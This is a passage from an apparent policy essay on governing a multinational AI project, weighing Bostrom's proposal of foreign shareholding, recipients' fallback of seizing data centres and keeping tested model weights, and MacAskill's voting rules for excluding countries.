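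Bostrom proposes giving foreigners shares in the company. Powerful Americans would own the same kind of shares and would resist any seizure that threatened their property. This arrangement would protect foreign shareholders as a group better than it would protect a single unpopular country. For example, in 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves without threatening most other investors.

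The recipients could seize data centres in their territory if the project broke its promises, which Bostrom mentions as a last resort. To make much use of the chips, they would also need a working copy of the weights, perhaps of an older model that inspectors had already tested, so that hospitals and power stations could keep running. Keeping a copy would carry the usual risks of theft and retraining. Open-weight models provide a similar reserve today because the best of them is only about three months behind the best public models. That reserve would become less useful every month if a single project pulled far ahead and published nothing.

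Voting rights would help only if they covered the decision to cut a country off. Under MacAskill's plan, a two-thirds vote decides whether a country is in good standing. The nine founding members hold 67 percent of the equity, so together they could exclude any country even if every other shareholder voted against them. The treaty could instead allow exclusion only after an independent court found that the country had broken a rule, or give the recipients a separate vote on exclusions. Other countries would have to insist on such a limit before the project succeeded.
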